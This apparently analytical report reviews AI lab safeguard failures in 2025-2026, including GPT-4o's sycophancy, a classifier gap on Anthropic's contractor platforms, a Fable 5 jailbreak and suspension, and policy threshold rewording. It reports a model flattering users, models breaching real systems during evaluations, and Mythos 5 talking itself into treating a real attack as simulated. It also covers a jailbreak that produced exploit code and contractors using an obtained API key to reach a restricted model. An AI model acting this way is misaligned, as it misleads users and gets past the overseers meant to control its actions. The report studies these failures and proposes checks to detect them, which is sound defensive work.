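By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from early use that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly, then began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a great many people could have encountered the fault in less than a week. OpenAI spotted it within two days because flattery is common and easy to recognise. A dangerous biology answer in one conversation out of a million probably wouldn't have shown up in user feedback.

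OpenAI then changed its launch review. Its blocking tests had mostly covered harm by malicious users, while it had used tests for deception and hallucination mainly to track progress. It promised to treat these problems, along with reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trial looks good. It also promised:

- tests for sycophancy before launch
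- more weight for hands-on testing in the final decision
- an early trial for volunteers before some launches
- public notes on known limitations, even for small updates

In 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults in how it followed instructions and reported its work. That decision is consistent with these promises. This doesn't prove that the promises led to the decision, but under the old process, OpenAI might have treated those faults only as something to improve next time.

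### The contractors without classifiers

A failure at Anthropic lasted much longer and directly concerned chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025, the company first released models with classifiers to block dangerous requests in these fields, but until April 2026 the classifiers didn't run on the platforms that contractors use to give feedback on its models. According to The Next Web's coverage of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the gap involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

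A flag meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Without the logging, nobody could find the problem except by going back to the raw transcripts. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers covered by Anthropic's CB-1 threshold. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have been hired as a red-teamer by one of its vendors.

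After discovering the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen every message people had sent during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

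This is fairly reassuring, but the check on the red-teaming transcripts was thin. If an attacker could have got in as a red-teamer, those transcripts are the obvious place to look. If an attacker had written five of the 378, a random sample of 30 would have had only about a 34% chance of including any of them. (This assumes Anthropic drew its sample from the flagged transcripts.) Staff could have read all 378 within days. It would also help to know how many of the red-teamers' harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag, because that would suggest how much it missed elsewhere.

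In February 2026, with the gap still open, Anthropic had rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August it revised the February rating to low, because the original assessment hadn't considered the feedback platforms. (Its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings also rose from very low to low that month, but because of incidents in its cyber evaluations.)

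The February report listed manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers among Anthropic's protections. Comparing the vetted users with everyone whose messages bypassed the classifiers could have exposed the gap, because tens of thousands of contractors would have been missing from the vetted list. A company can automate a similar check by sending a test message through each route to the model every day. The message is harmless, but the classifiers should always block it, so any answer triggers an alarm.

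In April 2026, Anthropic learned of another failure on the same platforms from an outsider's tip. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model, and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach the restricted Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the contractors had already had access for several weeks. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

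Mowshowitz is concerned about how long such mistakes last as well as the mistakes themselves. Anthropic said the classifier gap made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. Its monitoring also missed the evaluations in which its models broke into real systems. The office of US Rep. Casar wrote in a letter that the earliest of these incidents went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office argues in the letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

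One transcript contained a clear sign of trouble, where Mythos 5 correctly recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then persuaded itself that the environment was simulated. Logs like this are a safeguard only if a person or program reads them soon after the event.

The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Readers therefore can't tell whether other companies have fewer gaps or just haven't disclosed them, and it would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic is unusually careless.

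### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with the less restricted Mythos 5, which went only to a small number of trusted partners. On June 12, the US government issued an export control directive requiring the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and users got Fable 5 back the next day.

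The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government claimed a jailbreak had given Fable the abilities of Mythos.

Anthropic disputed this on the first evening, saying the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. In later tests, it found that other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every other model it tried, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that's right, the behaviour wasn't new, and the suspension took almost nothing away from attackers, because Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

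There is still a reasonable case for the government's caution. Safeguards were all that separated Fable 5's users from the abilities of Mythos 5, and someone who finds a small hole in them may then find a larger one. That could justify a few days of testing. It is harder to judge whether it justified 18 days, because the order contained no specific details of the concern and most of the reassuring evidence comes from Anthropic. The company says researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said only that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

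Anthropic warned that recalling models over every narrow jailbreak would essentially stop developers from releasing new ones. It wants any government power to block releases to follow a transparent legal process. Mythos 5 became available again first, on June 26, although it has fewer safeguards. The government had approved the US organisations that received it, but couldn't do the same for the general public.

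Before restoring Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and Opus 4.8 answers those instead. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch the main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports.

The dispute was fairly predictable because Anthropic had said at launch that some jailbreaks would succeed, and developers and governments had not agreed how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic proposed its severity scale only after the dispute. A rehearsal would also have shown that Anthropic had no way to withdraw a model from foreign nationals alone.

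### Disputes over whether a company followed its policy

The dispute over whether Anthropic had to define ASL-4 before releasing Claude Opus 4 was about which version of its policy applied. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about the threshold for novel weapons, which Anthropic reworded shortly before it released Mythos 5. He expects any leading developer to change a threshold, or work around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects developers to treat an obviously dangerous model as over the threshold, whatever the wording.

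Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what seem like good release decisions. But he objects that people in a hurry to launch will find reasons to discount an inconvenient result, so he thinks a company should honour its thresholds even when it has such reasons. Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification.

Anthropic can amend its policy, so rewording the threshold didn't by itself break a rule. But an outsider who reads only the final text can't tell whether the change was an honest correction or merely convenient. A developer could avoid most suspicion by applying the version in force when testing began and using any looser wording only from the next model onward.

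Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked it whether the draft of the August Risk Report misrepresented or omitted what the company knew. After a 24-minute review, the model called the section it examined largely faithful, but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said it would have addressed some of them in more detail if it had had more time.

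The criticisms from Anthropic's own model are specific enough for a person to check, although the model is hardly an independent reviewer. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the report but had not by the time Anthropic published it.

### Failures and their visible signs

The checks in the last column are this report's suggestions.

| Failure | Visible sign | Check that might have caught it |
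|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o becomes sycophantic, April 2025 | Testers said it felt slightly off; staff already knew of the risk | A sycophancy test, and a written answer to each tester's doubts before launch |
| Contractors use models without biological classifiers, May 2025 to April 2026 | No blocked or logged messages from platforms with about 400,000 exchanges a day | A daily test message through every route to the model |
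| Anthropic rates the weapons risk too low, February 2026 | The assessment left out the feedback platforms | A comparison of vetted users with everyone who bypasses the classifiers |
| Contractors reach Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | Use of a restricted model outside assigned work | An alert when an unapproved account uses a restricted model |
| Anthropic's models breach real systems during evaluations, from April 2026 | Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that the attack might be real | Automated review of transcripts within days |
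| Fable 5 goes offline for all users, June 2026 | No agreed scale for jailbreaks; no reliable check of nationality | A severity scale agreed before launch, and a rehearsal of partial withdrawal |
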